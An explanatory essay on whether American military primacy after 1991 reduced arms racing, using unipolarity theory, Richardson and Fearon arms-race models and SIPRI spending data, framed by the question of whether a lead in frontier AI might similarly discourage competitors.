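# Did American dominance after the Cold War reduce arms racing, and would a lead in AI do the same?

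## What American primacy was and how arms races are recognised

American primacy is the period that began in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the world's only great power. The two countries had spent more than four decades arming against each other. No other state now came close to matching American power, and in 1999 the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that a lead this large gives other states reason not to compete. If he was right, arms racing should have declined under American primacy. A large lead in another field, such as frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), might discourage competitors in the same way.

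The claim that American primacy reduced arms racing is hard to test because the Soviet collapse both created that primacy and ended the rivalry behind the Cold War arms race. Either change could explain why states armed less after 1991. A lull in rivalry may be enough, even without a dominant power. Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson (2016), in *Arms Races in International Politics*, a history of the subject since the nineteenth century, note that military spending stagnated or fell worldwide in the 1920s as well as in the 1990s. International tension was low in both decades, but the 1920s had several great powers, none of them dominant.

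### One great power among independent states

Unipolarity is a system of independent states in which only one is a great power. Monteiro's article *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011–12) lists three features. First, the states are legally equal, unlike the societies ruled by an empire. Second, no government stands above them, because the great power's lead is incomplete and other states can still act independently on matters they care about more than it does. A state that could control the foreign policy of all the others would be a hegemon. Third, the great power has no competitor.

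By this standard, the United States after the Cold War is the only case. Napoleon's France could not match the British navy, and the United States of the late 1940s faced stronger Soviet conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. One case lasting a few decades is weak evidence for a general rule. We also can't separate the effects of having the lead from the effects of how it was used. As Monteiro points out, Washington pursued dominance throughout, so nobody has seen how other states would behave towards a sole great power that kept to itself.

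Monteiro adds that a system stops being unipolar as soon as competition emerges. This makes it true by definition that nobody races against the sole great power. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) avoids this problem by defining unipolarity through resources alone. One state must hold an especially large share of them and excel in every kind: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and competent institutions. How other states respond can then be tested against evidence.

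The American lead in resources was enormous. In 2006, according to tables compiled by Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States produced 27.5 percent of the world's gross domestic product (GDP) and accounted for 46 percent of its military spending. China's economy was a fifth the size of America's, and its military budget was less than a tenth the size. In 2004, the United States spent more than six times as much on military research and development as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined.

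The lead has since narrowed, though Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, maintain that the United States is still well ahead. How much it has narrowed depends on the measure. In 2023 China's GDP was about 65 percent of the American figure at market exchange rates. The gap was wider in most of the military systems that Brooks and Wohlforth compared. They counted 13 kinds of system that let a military control the open sea, the air and space, including nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers, satellites and heavy transport planes. China had less than 20 percent of the American level in eight of them and more than a third in only two. China also earned less from foreign use of its patents and other intellectual property, with almost $12 billion in 2021 against $125 billion for the United States.

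### The dispute over dates

Analysts agree that the American lead has shrunk but disagree about whether it has shrunk enough to end unipolarity. Brooks and Wohlforth say it has not, though they think the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s has become "partial unipolarity". Josep Borrell, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, dated the start of a multipolar world to the 2008 financial crisis, according to Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar*, which rejects the claim that the world is multipolar. Many others date it to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

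Much of this depends on how strong a state must be to count as a great power. Brooks and Wohlforth look for a state that roughly matches the strongest one. Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, replies that historians have never applied so strict a test. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all counted as great powers, though they were far weaker than the strongest state of their day. On this view, a state qualifies if it can influence the decisions of other leading states and perform well against them in war, and China now can. Brooks and Wohlforth think the Soviet comparison makes China look stronger than it is. The Soviet Union had an army in the middle of Europe, spent more than a tenth of its GDP on defence, and for most of the Cold War faced weapons simple enough to copy quickly.

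Shifrinson also treats American efforts to enlist India and Japan against China as a sign that unipolarity is over. That may be a sound description of world politics, but using it to date the end of unipolarity here would bring back the circularity in Monteiro's definition. The safest evidence comes from 1991 to 2008, years that both camps generally accept as unipolar. The later years are still useful as a test, because if a large lead suppresses arms racing, racing should pick up as the lead shrinks, whatever the system is called.

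### Build-ups and arms races

A build-up is any sustained rise in a state's military power. An arms race is a build-up by two or more rivals in which each side arms in response to the other. The political scientist Samuel Huntington used a similar definition in 1958, requiring that the increase be competitive and result from conflicting aims or mutual fear. Routine replacement of old equipment does not count, although Mahnken and colleagues concede that nobody has found the level of spending at which routine upgrading becomes a race.

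Nazi Germany's rearmament after 1933 began as a build-up, because Hitler wanted the means to overturn the European order and was not reacting to rearmament by his neighbours. It became a race as Britain, France and the Soviet Union responded, above all after the Sudeten crisis of 1938. The American build-up of the 1990s never became a race. Guided weapons rose from 8 percent of the munitions the United States used in the Gulf War of 1991 to 68 percent of those it used in Iraq in 2003. Mahnken, in his own chapter of the book, finds that no rival drove the change. American planners wanted to win wars faster and at less cost, and the technology made this possible.

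The usual account of how races work is the action-reaction model: one country arms, a second arms in response, and the first responds in turn. Neither needs to want war. Weapons that make one state safer can make another less safe, a bind that scholars call the security dilemma. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson put the idea into two equations, for the rates at which the arms of countries A and B change:

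change in A = k × B − a × A + g

change in B = l × A − b × B + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure how much cost slows further arming, an effect that grows with a country's own arsenal. The terms g and h represent grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. A build-up can come from g alone, but a race requires both k and l to be above zero. The arsenals grow without limit if k × l is greater than a × b, and otherwise they level off.

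The equations also show why it is hard to separate the effect of primacy after 1991 from the effect of the Soviet-American rivalry ending. The end of the rivalry removed much of the grievance, g and h. Primacy, if it matters, works mainly through the reaction terms, by changing how a follower responds to a leader it cannot match. Either change would lower total arming.

Other explanations focus on domestic pressures. Armed services compete for budgets, arms firms and laboratories lobby for new projects, and political leaders act on ideology and worry about elections. These pressures can start a build-up without any prompting from abroad, as they did with Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900. They explain less well why several countries so often expand their forces at the same time, which is easier to explain if each is reacting to the others. Using global data for 1960 to 1999, Collier and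 Hoeffler estimate in *Military expenditure* that reactions between neighbours more than double an initial rise in one country's spending.

### Counting races

Researchers studying whether arms races cause war used to start with a list of military disputes and look for racing beforehand, which misses any race that prevented a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified races first, whether or not a dispute followed. They counted two states as being in an arms race if the states were strategic rivals, meaning that their leaders saw each other as enemies, and if each one's arming depended on the other's. Their list covers rivals from 1816 to 1993. As documented in peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, it has 71 races and gives the two states and the first and last years of each.

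The list covers only conventional arms and stops in 1993, which limits its use for studying American primacy. Later researchers have had to extend it past 1993.

Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who studied Greece and Turkey back to 1828, accept that rivalry matters but doubt that it proves two states were arming against each other. Two rivals may expand their forces at the same time by coincidence, because each has another enemy or because military technology is changing everywhere. Rivalries can also last for generations (the Greek-Turkish one ran from 1827 to 1930 and resumed in 1955), with build-ups in only some of those years. They therefore calculate each country's average rate of military growth within a period of rivalry and pick out the years in which both countries grew faster than their own average. They call this a mutual military build-up and leave historians to establish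 whether it was an arms race.

Whether a study finds an arms race can depend on its method. Some researchers found a possible Greek-Turkish arms race in 1975–78. Others found no mutual build-up at any time, even though the two countries fought four wars. Yet Nioutsikos and colleagues describe a clear naval race just before the First World War. After losing to the Greek fleet, the Ottoman Empire ordered two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later than the Ottoman ships, so Greek leaders seriously considered attacking first.

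### What to measure

Spending totals are the easiest measure to find, but they are often misleading, partly because they depend on what governments disclose. In the book edited by Mahnken and colleagues, Tai Ming Cheung estimated from company accounts that China's actual spending on developing and buying weapons in 2012 was at least 50 percent higher than official figures implied. Totals can also move in the opposite direction to the military burden, which is military spending as a share of GDP. The American burden was about 4 percent in 2006, down from an average of nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970, yet the American lead in share of world military spending had never been larger.

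Counting weapons is a closer measure of what armies can do, but it treats unequal weapons as equal. Brooks and Wohlforth count 68 American nuclear submarines and 12 Chinese ones, but add that the American boats are too quiet for China to track, while the Chinese ones are noisy enough to follow in deep water. Counts also work badly when two sides buy different weapons. A country that fears aircraft carriers may respond by building missiles to sink them, which would not show up in a comparison of fleets.

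Quality matters most in a technological competition, but there is no good way to measure it. Some economists use spending per soldier as a rough proxy. Better weapons can also let a state build up its military power while spending less. Satellite guidance, for example, made accurate bombs so much cheaper that an air force could destroy more targets on a smaller budget. A fall in spending after 1991 is therefore weak evidence that states stopped competing, though the evidence is stronger if the number of weapons and the pace of new programmes also fell.

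Whether a country is at war also doesn't show whether it is in an arms race. Monteiro counts the United States at war in 13 of the 22 years after 1989, a period in which it had no rival to race against. Statistical findings on arming and war also differ depending on what is counted. Gibler and colleagues found that arms races between rivals made disputes and wars more likely. In *Military Spending and War* (2025), Benmelech and the economist João Monteiro (a different Monteiro) looked at all increases in military spending in 161 countries over 75 years. A rise of 12 percent had no detectable effect on conflict in the short run and was associated with a 2 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. The two results are compatible because most increases in spending are not part of a race, and most of the conflicts in the larger dataset are civil wars.

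### What each answer would look like

If American primacy reduced arms racing, even rivals with little stake in the Soviet-American contest should have raced less after 1991 than before. States rich enough to challenge the United States should have chosen not to, most clearly in the fields where its lead was greatest, and their officials should have given the size of that lead as a reason. This restraint should also have weakened as the lead shrank.

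If primacy had no effect, the cuts should be concentrated in the United States, the former Soviet Union and their Cold War allies, and should end once those countries had adjusted to the loss of their enemy. Elsewhere, arming should depend on local disputes, national income and domestic politics, much as it did before.

If American primacy increased arms racing, states at odds with Washington should have sped up their weapons programmes after displays of American power and chosen weapons specifically suited to fighting American forces. Mahnken and colleagues name the Gulf War of 1991, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and the Kosovo war of 1999 as events that may have had this effect on Russia or China. Even a clear reaction would become an arms race only once the United States began to arm in reply.

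These patterns can occur together. A lead might discourage Germany or Japan from competing, drive China to build missiles, and have no effect on India and Pakistan. A world total would hide these differences, so the evidence has to be examined country by country and weapon by weapon.

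## Why a large military lead might discourage rivals or provoke them

In the 1990s most scholars expected American primacy to be brief and prone to conflict. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that it would be lasting and peaceful. He was writing about rivalry in general, including arms racing.

### The argument for restraint

Wohlforth's first premise, in a passage that Monteiro quotes, is that no major power could follow a policy that depended on beating the United States in a war or a long rivalry. He expected the American lead to last for decades. A government that entered an arms race for world leadership would therefore spend a great deal and lose.

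That is a good reason not to race for first place, but a weaker reason not to arm at all, because a state can deter an attack without coming anywhere near American strength. Monteiro counts eight other countries, all with nuclear weapons, that could deter any state, including the United States.

The second premise is that the United States had the means and the motive to ease rivalries between other states. It could maintain alliances and other security institutions, and its support for one side in a quarrel would leave little doubt about who would win. Neighbours would then have less need to arm against each other. The motive is harder to establish. Monteiro points out that a sole great power can defend the existing borders, alignments and distribution of power, try to change them in its own favour, or leave the rest of the world alone. Wohlforth's argument works only if the United States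 defends them, and he named American withdrawal as the main threat to the peace he described.

Third, Wohlforth thought that states had less to lose by siding with the United States than by balancing against it, that is, by arming or forming alliances to offset its strength. Geography made balancing harder. The United States is an ocean away from every other potential great power, while the others sit in or around Eurasia, close to one another. A state that armed heavily enough to challenge Washington would alarm its neighbours first, and they would push back. This protects the American lead, but partly through local arming. The United States might avoid a race with a rising Asian power because that power's neighbours were already in one. Monteiro also doubts that every state is better off not opposing the United States. In his own theory, some weak states lose less by resisting than by complying.

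Wohlforth wrote that his argument applied with less force to competition between regional powers, or between a second-rank state and a weaker country without close ties to Washington. Continued arms racing between India and Pakistan would therefore do little to weaken his argument, but a race between China and Japan would weaken it a lot, because the United States is deeply involved in East Asian security.

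American officials had already considered a policy of discouraging rivals. In 1992 the *New York Times* reported on a leaked Pentagon planning document under a headline about "insuring no rivals develop". The government later dropped the language, but Monteiro notes that it closely resembles Wohlforth's argument. This complicates the claim that primacy calms competition, because a rival that hears of such a plan may conclude that catching up is hopeless, or that the United States intends to keep it weak and it had better arm while it can.

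### The prediction that rivals would balance

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, expected other great powers to emerge soon and challenge the United States. In his theory, each state must look after its own security. Weaker states have reason to worry about a dominant power even when it behaves well, because nothing guarantees that it will continue to. The theory therefore predicts that they will arm or find allies, and that the size of the American lead will itself give them a motive to compete.

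Christopher Layne similarly predicted in 1993 that unipolarity would give way to a world of several great powers between 2000 and 2010. The dates make his prediction easier to test than Waltz's "soon", and it did badly. In 2006, when Layne still argued that the end of unipolarity was coming, China spent far less on its military than the United States, and no alliance of major powers had formed to make up the difference.

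Waltz and Wohlforth agree that states respond to power, but they disagree about what happens when one state has far more of it than the rest. Waltz argues that a larger lead produces more fear, and that followers will gain the means to act on it as their economies grow. Wohlforth thinks that beyond some point the burden of resisting outweighs the fear. In 2023, Brooks and Wohlforth still argued that the world largely lacked the kind of balancing seen in earlier centuries. The Cato Institute published a reply that year, objecting that the existence of balancing, rather than its intensity, shows how power is distributed. That may be the right test of whether the world is still unipolar, but intensity matters more for arms racing. A follower that adds a few ships in response to the leader is balancing, but the leader may not need to respond.

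In 2005 the political scientist Robert Pape offered an explanation in *International Security* for why there had been so little military balancing, meaning arms buildups or alliances, against the United States. He argued that other states had turned to "soft balancing", using diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to delay American actions or make them more expensive. His main example was resistance to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations, and Turkey refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory. Pape warned that such cooperation could develop into military balancing if the United States continued to act alone.

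Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied in the same issue. They accepted that governments had obstructed the United States but doubted that fear of American power was the reason. Governments also obstruct each other because they disagree about a policy, want to sell something, worry about their own region or face an election. Russia, for example, had commercial reasons to sell weapons and nuclear technology to countries that Washington disliked. Behaviour counts as balancing only if it is a response to American power and the other motives are too weak to explain it.

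If Pape is right, low military spending in the 1990s and 2000s could have hidden a wish to resist, and states would arm once they could afford to. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, a country's hostile vote at the United Nations is a poor guide to its future defence spending. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2002) still urged the United States to act with restraint and magnanimity. Their 2008 book, *World Out of Balance*, held that balancing no longer constrained the United States but that foreign policy under George W. Bush had nevertheless taken a wrong turn.

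### Five ways a lead could affect arming

These arguments involve several processes. Each can fail while the others continue, so it helps to consider them separately.

A large military lead discourages a rival if the rival arms less because it sees no prospect of catching up. The rival expects the leader to outspend it whatever it does, decides that the benefit of catching up isn't worth the cost, and spends the money on other things. Discouragement fails when the rival can get what it wants without matching the leader. A country that fears invasion, for example, may need only a few nuclear weapons. A rival that is only waiting can also look discouraged. A government that expects its economy to grow quickly may postpone a build-up for twenty years, and for most of that time it will seem to have given up.

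When the leader guarantees an ally's security, the ally expects help in a war and buys fewer weapons, so its neighbours have less to fear from it. The savings disappear if the ally begins to doubt the guarantee or if the leader demands that allies do more for themselves. The forces that reassure an ally can also frighten neighbouring countries.

Low military spending by a country such as Germany fits two explanations equally well: the American lead discouraged it from competing, or the American guarantee protected it. The best way to tell them apart is to find a case in which the guarantee became less certain while the lead stayed the same. An ally that had relied on the guarantee would then arm more, but a rival discouraged by the lead would have no new reason to.

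Denial means detecting a follower's weapons programme and stopping it with export controls, sanctions, inspections or force, whether or not the follower still wants the weapon. A programme can survive if the follower makes the crucial parts itself, buys them from a third country or hides the work. Threats of force can also backfire, because a government that expects an attack has a reason to finish its weapon sooner.

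The argument that a lead provokes rivals is closest to Waltz's. The leader's forces let it attack or coerce the follower, and the follower arms because it can't be sure the leader won't. Monteiro argues that this uncertainty is worse under unipolarity, because no equal power holds the leader back. The follower may choose very different weapons from the leader's, as China did with its missiles. Smith (2020) reports an economic argument for this in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. If a technology rewards scale, the side that is ahead pulls further ahead, and weaker opponents do better to look for another method, including terrorism. A lead does not provoke the follower to arm when the follower does not think it is a likely target, or when no weapon within its means would make it safer.

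States can imitate a military leader even when it doesn't threaten them. The leader shows that a weapon or method works, and followers copy it without repeating the leader's failed experiments. Allies imitate as readily as rivals do. Waltz expected competition to make states more alike in this way. But a follower may see exactly what the leader has built and still lack the engineers, factories or trained crews to reproduce it.

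Discouragement, protection and denial reduce arming, while provocation and imitation increase it. A single American action can have several of these effects. Selling Japan a missile-defence system, for instance, might remove Japan's need to build missiles of its own, prompt China to build more, and give engineers in both countries a design to learn from.

### When a follower stops responding

In the basic form of Richardson's equations, a military lead never discourages a rival from arming. If the leader doubles its arsenal, the follower wants more weapons than before, however far behind it already is.

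Richardson had noticed the problem by 1939, when he published a version of his model with an extra term he called "submissiveness". He explained the motives behind it in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951). Governments buy arms in peacetime to overawe possible enemies, but the arms provoke those enemies to prepare their defences. A realistic model needs to include both effects, along with complaints about the cost.

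The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real country. Let x be the leader's arms, which stay fixed, and y the follower's. The follower's arms change each year by

0.3x[1 − s(x − y)] − 0.5y + 10

Here 0.3 is the strength of the follower's reaction, 0.5 is how strongly cost restrains the follower, and 10 is the effect of grievances. The number s, which measures submissiveness, multiplies the gap between the two arsenals, so it has no effect when they are equal and matters more as the leader pulls ahead.

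With no submissiveness (s = 0) and x at 100, the follower's arms stop changing when 30 − 0.5y + 10 = 0, which gives y = 80. If x rises to 200, y rises to 140, so the leader's build-up causes the follower to build up too.

When s = 0.01 and x = 100, the expression is 10 − 0.2y, and the follower settles at 50. If the leader then raises x to 200, the expression becomes 0.1y − 50, which is −45 at y = 50, so the follower disarms until it has nothing left. Calculating the result for some smaller leads shows where the response reverses.

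| Leader's arms | Follower's arms, no submissiveness (s = 0) | Follower's arms, some submissiveness (s = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 65 | 57 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 120 | 92 | 20 |
| 200 | 140 | 0 (starting from 50) |

When the model includes submissiveness, a modest lead makes the follower arm more and a large lead makes it arm less. If the leader has 120 units of arms, the gap is 100 and the term in square brackets is zero. The follower then no longer responds to the leader's arms, and keeps 20 units only because of its grievances. The follower could rearm if the lead shrinks. In the table, its arms nearly triple when the leader falls back from 120 units to 75.

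Waltz and Wohlforth therefore disagree about whether a large gap leads the follower to build up its arms or cut back. The equation can't settle this because the answer depends on s, which the mathematics doesn't determine. Its value probably varies. A government that thinks its survival is at stake should be less submissive than one competing for prestige, and nuclear weapons may let a weak state ignore a large gap in other forces. The equation also measures each side's arms with a single number, so it can't represent a follower that scraps its battleships and buys submarines.

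*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes on Richardson's work, describes another version of his model, in which each country reacts to the difference between its rival's arms and its own. A country tries harder to catch up the further behind it is, which is the opposite of submissiveness. Richardson called this motive rivalry, as distinct from fear. In the equations for rivalry, arms levels always settle at a stable point. Since runaway races do occur, he concluded that the equations were inadequate as a full description, but he had no doubt that rivalry had some effect.

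His own evidence is of little use for judging the effect of large gaps. He tested the basic equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from a combined £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The growth fitted his prediction very closely, but he had only four data points, and the two alliances were so similar in size that he gave them the same coefficients. Smith adds that steady exponential growth does not prove that either side was reacting to the other, since pressure from each country's own arms industry could produce the same curve. Surveys of later statistical work found limited support for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 until about 1997, but the relationship broke down around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons.

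In *Arms Races*, Miller and Pitcher used data from seven races to compare Richardson's basic model with one in which the follower's arms rise exponentially with the leader's. The exponential model did better, which suggests that followers react more and more strongly as the leader arms, as they might if a lead provoked them. But all seven cases were arms races, so the sample would have excluded any country that saw the leader's arsenal and gave up.

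Economic theory gives some support to the view that a large lead discourages rivals. In the economist Eric Rasmusen's model of competition, a leader tries harder than a follower, and both try harder when they are level than when one is ahead. That matches the part of the table in which the follower's arms decline. But the model assumes that the contestants are competing for position, whereas a state that arms to avoid conquest may accept coming second as long as it can defend itself.

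### When states can choose to attack

Richardson said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *Arming and Arms Races*, by the political scientist James Fearon (2011), replaces these automatic reactions with decisions. In its model, two states choose in each period whether to build a unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and chooses whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms, and conquest brings the winner a lasting gain.

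Suppose an attacker needs three times as many arms as the defender. A state with 2 units is in danger from a rival with 7, but one more unit would make it safe, so it builds. If the rival has 9 units, one more would still leave the weaker state open to defeat, so it stops building. Here too, the follower stops arming once the gap is wide enough, but in this model the stronger state then attacks and takes it over. A follower that gives up arming is safe only if the leader does not want to conquer it, or if something outside the model, such as an ally, protects it.

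In the model, restraint can also arise without dominance, because equal states build fewer arms when an attacker needs a larger advantage to win. Starting from zero, two equal states build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. They stop at one unit each if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, at three if it needs one and a half times as many, and at eleven if a 10 percent advantage is enough. Weapons that make conquest harder could therefore have reduced arms racing after 1991 whether or not one country was far ahead.

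Fearon (2018) argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that arms not only deter attack and take territory but also influence how states settle other disputes. A government may therefore want a stronger military even when it expects no war, because strength improves the bargains it can get. Two states can save money by agreeing, openly or tacitly, to limit this competition. But a state that cuts its forces too deeply invites an attack, and Fearon calls this limit on how far they can cut the "war constraint".

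When one state arms to deter another, it can lead both to spend more on arms. The first state must pay for its arms every year that peace lasts, so peace becomes less attractive to it compared with a war that might remove both the rival and the expense. The rival must then arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace more expensive for the rival too. Scholars usually attribute the security dilemma to states' uncertainty about each other's aims, but in Fearon's model these costs arise even without that uncertainty.

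When the two states differ in size, the model predicts that the smaller one will carry the higher military burden. The larger state can draw on far more resources for a sudden build-up and attack, so the smaller one needs enough forces to survive that. Two effects work in the opposite direction. A small country is a less valuable prize, so it can deter conquest with smaller forces. The larger country also has to deter a neighbour that is unlikely to win but would gain a great deal if it did.

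A follower can fit this prediction and still remain far behind. A country with a fifth of its rival's income that spends twice as large a share of it on arms still spends only two-fifths as much. A low spending total is therefore poor evidence that a country was discouraged, and its military burden, the share of income it spends on arms, is a better guide. If the American lead discouraged rivals, the burdens of the countries most at odds with Washington should have fallen after 1991. If Fearon's logic was stronger, those countries should have kept spending a large share of their income on arms, even as countries under American protection cut back.

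## World military spending from 1987 to 2025

World military spending peaked in 1987, fell by more than a third to a low in 1998, and then rose to a record $2,887 billion in 2025. These figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which maintains the most extensive public database of military budgets. Most of the fall came after 1990, but it is weak evidence that the American lead reduced military competition. The two Cold War rivals made almost all of the net cuts, the decline started before the Soviet collapse, and spending elsewhere grew while the American lead was widening.

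*What Happened to the Peace Dividend?* (Clements, Gupta and Schiff, 1997) estimated that military spending took up 3.6 percent of the world's GDP in 1990 but only 2.4 percent five years later. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (SIPRI, 2026) puts it at 2.5 percent in 2025. Real spending has more than doubled since 1998, but the world economy has grown too, so military spending takes up about the same share of GDP as it did thirty years ago.

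The data are weakest around the end of the Cold War, the period that matters most here. According to the notes in Our World in Data's *Military spending*, SIPRI has no meaningful world total before 1988 because it lacks figures for the Soviet Union. The 1987 peak comes from an older series. SIPRI also lacks Soviet data for 1991, the year American primacy began, so it gives no world total for that year. Mixing editions is risky because SIPRI revises its estimates. The table therefore uses only SIPRI's *Military expenditure by region in constant US dollars* (2020), which runs to 2019.

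Military spending in billions of 2018 dollars, excluding Iraq:

| Year | World | North America | Eastern Europe | Rest of Europe | Asia and Oceania | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1,538 | 675 | 277 | 321 | 136 | 129 |
| 1990 | 1,460 | 642 | 218 | 310 | 150 | 140 |
| 1992 | 1,217 | 598 | 48 | 290 | 160 | 121 |
| 1998 | 1,054 | 461 | 17 | 259 | 181 | 136 |
| 2001 | 1,139 | 484 | 27 | 266 | 208 | 154 |
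| 2011 | 1,794 | 858 | 58 | 272 | 366 | 240 |
| 2014 | 1,743 | 703 | 75 | 253 | 423 | 289 |
| 2019 | 1,914 | 741 | 72 | 294 | 531 | 276 |

"Eastern Europe" means the Soviet Union up to 1990, and Russia and nearby successor states after that. "North America" means the United States and Canada, but the United States accounts for nearly all of the region's military spending.

### Who made the cuts

World spending fell by $484 billion between 1988 and 1998. Eastern Europe accounted for $260 billion of that, or 54 percent, and North America for $214 billion, or 44 percent. The rest of the world spent only about $10 billion less in 1998 than in 1988. Western and central European countries cut about $62 billion, but increases in Asia and the Middle East offset most of that. Outside Europe, North America and the former Soviet Union, spending rose by a fifth.

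The Soviet part of this split is the least certain. In SIPRI's table, Eastern Europe's spending in 1998 was about a sixteenth of the Soviet level ten years earlier. The United Nations' *Global military expenditures* puts Russia's 1998 spending at a fifth of what the Soviet Union had spent, a much smaller drop. If that ratio is right and SIPRI's Soviet figure for 1988 is too high, the Soviet and Russian cut was about $70 billion, and North America accounts for nearly three-quarters of the world decline. On either estimate, the two sides of the Cold War arms race made almost all of the net cuts.

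The source of the cuts changed over the decade. From 1988 to 1990 the Soviet Union reduced its spending by $59 billion and North America by $33 billion, while the rest of the world spent slightly more. The largest drop, $243 billion, came between 1990 and 1992, and 70 percent of it was in Eastern Europe. From 1992 to 1998, when the United States had no equal, North America made 84 percent of the remaining cuts.

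This last figure fits poorly with the argument that the American lead discouraged rivals, because the fall in spending in these years came mainly from the United States itself. The United States may have felt able to cut because it was so far ahead. It may also have cut because its main enemy was gone, and would have done the same in a world of several equal powers at peace.

Russia's military budget fell by more than 60 percent in real terms between 1992 and 1998, while the United States was dominant, according to *Military expenditure and arms production* (Sköns, Loose-Weintraub and colleagues, 2001), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. The budget then grew by 24 percent in 1999 and by roughly 16 percent in 2000, which the chapter attributes to a change in government policy and a stronger economy. The American lead had not shrunk in the meantime, which suggests that Russia had cut spending because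 it was short of money rather than because the lead had made it give up competing.

Spending on weapons fell along with total military spending in the 1990s, so the savings did not come only from soldiers' pay. NATO members other than France, whose figures are not comparable, spent 37 percent less on equipment in 2000 than in 1987, after adjusting for inflation. The volume of world arms imports declined from 1987 to 1994 and then levelled off.

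Measuring the decline from 1987 exaggerates it, because spending peaked that year after what Sköns and colleagues call an extraordinary build-up, led by the United States under Ronald Reagan and joined by the Soviet Union and both countries' allies. World spending in 2000 was about 40 percent below that peak but only about 15 percent below its 1975 level, so part of the fall was a reversal of the build-up.

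### The burden and tight budgets

The military burden, or military spending as a share of GDP, fell in more countries than total spending did. Clements and Gupta found that it fell in 90 of 130 countries between 1990 and 1995. The formerly communist economies cut it most, by about 5 percent of GDP. Industrial countries, Africa and Asia each cut it by less than 1 percent of GDP. Other datasets, which left out the former Soviet Union and covered fewer countries, showed declines of only 0.4 to 0.7 percent of GDP from 1990 to 1994.

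A shortage of money explains some of this. Of 51 countries with complete data for 1985 to 1992, 29 reduced total government spending as a share of GDP. They cut military spending by an average of 1.7 percent of GDP, which accounted for 28 percent of their total spending cuts. In the 22 countries where total government spending grew, military spending hardly changed as a share of GDP.

Earlier research had found that governments tended to protect their armed forces when they cut budgets. Clements and Gupta suggest that this changed because international tension had fallen as the Cold War eased, which let governments with tight budgets take more of the savings from the military. American primacy could also have made military cuts seem safer, but most of the period Clements and Gupta studied came before it began.

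SIPRI's 1999 yearbook gave a similar explanation. Elisabeth Sköns and her co-authors attributed the decline since 1987 to the end of the Cold War and to restrictive government budgets. They thought governments had also come to use military money somewhat more efficiently. They did not list the size of the American lead among the causes.

### The uninterrupted rise in Asia and Oceania

Spending in Asia and Oceania has risen every year since at least 1989. It grew by a third between 1988 and 1998, while the world total fell by almost a third. South-East Asian countries raised their spending by 45 percent, East Asian countries by 35 percent and South Asian countries by 30 percent. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 slowed the growth in regional spending but did not stop it.

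This is a serious exception, because Wohlforth expected American involvement to ease rivalries in East Asia in particular. The region had large American forces and several of the United States' closest allies, so if the American lead had a general calming effect, it should have been visible there.

However, rising budgets do not prove that Asian countries were racing. Their economies were growing quickly, and governments may simply have spent more because they could afford to. Clements and Gupta found that Asia's military spending fell slightly as a share of GDP between 1990 and 1995, even as it rose in real terms. Benmelech and Monteiro found that GDP and GDP per person alone account for 81 percent of the variation in military spending in their data.

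A country with a growing economy can build a formidable military without spending a larger share of GDP on it. If its GDP triples and the share stays the same, its military spending also triples, and its neighbours may respond to the weapons even if the share hasn't risen. China is the most important case. Asian spending totals are therefore evidence against the idea that American primacy made countries reduce their forces, but they don't show whether Asian governments would have spent even more without it.

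### The rise after 1998 and the pause after 2011

The recovery began before the attacks of 11 September 2001. World spending rose by 8 percent between 1998 and 2001, and North America contributed only about a quarter of the increase, slightly less than Asia and Oceania. SIPRI's 2000 yearbook named the United States, France, Russia and China as the main sources of the rise in 1999, and Sköns and colleagues found increases in every region over 1999 and 2000 combined.

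World military spending rose by $650 billion between 2001 and 2010, and North America accounted for $383 billion of that, or 59 percent. The United States led this growth while fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq against opponents with far smaller budgets. Most of this build-up by the leading power was not a response to arming by another major power.

Other countries also spent more. Asia and Oceania added $144 billion over the same nine years, and the Middle East about $45 billion. Eastern Europe's spending doubled but was still only a quarter of the Soviet level of 1990. Western Europe's grew by 6 percent.

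World spending then fell by about 3 percent between 2011 and 2014, a decline that SIPRI (2020) places after the global financial and economic crisis. As in the mid-1990s, American cuts obscured what was happening elsewhere. North America reduced its spending by $155 billion, or 18 percent, while the rest of the world increased spending by $104 billion, or 11 percent, with increases in most regions.

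Growth resumed in 2015 and has continued for eleven years. Benmelech and Monteiro note that it accelerated after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In real terms, world spending rose by 41 percent between 2016 and 2025. Over that period, European spending doubled, spending in Asia and Oceania rose by 48 percent, and US spending rose by 11 percent.

### Did the timing follow the American lead?

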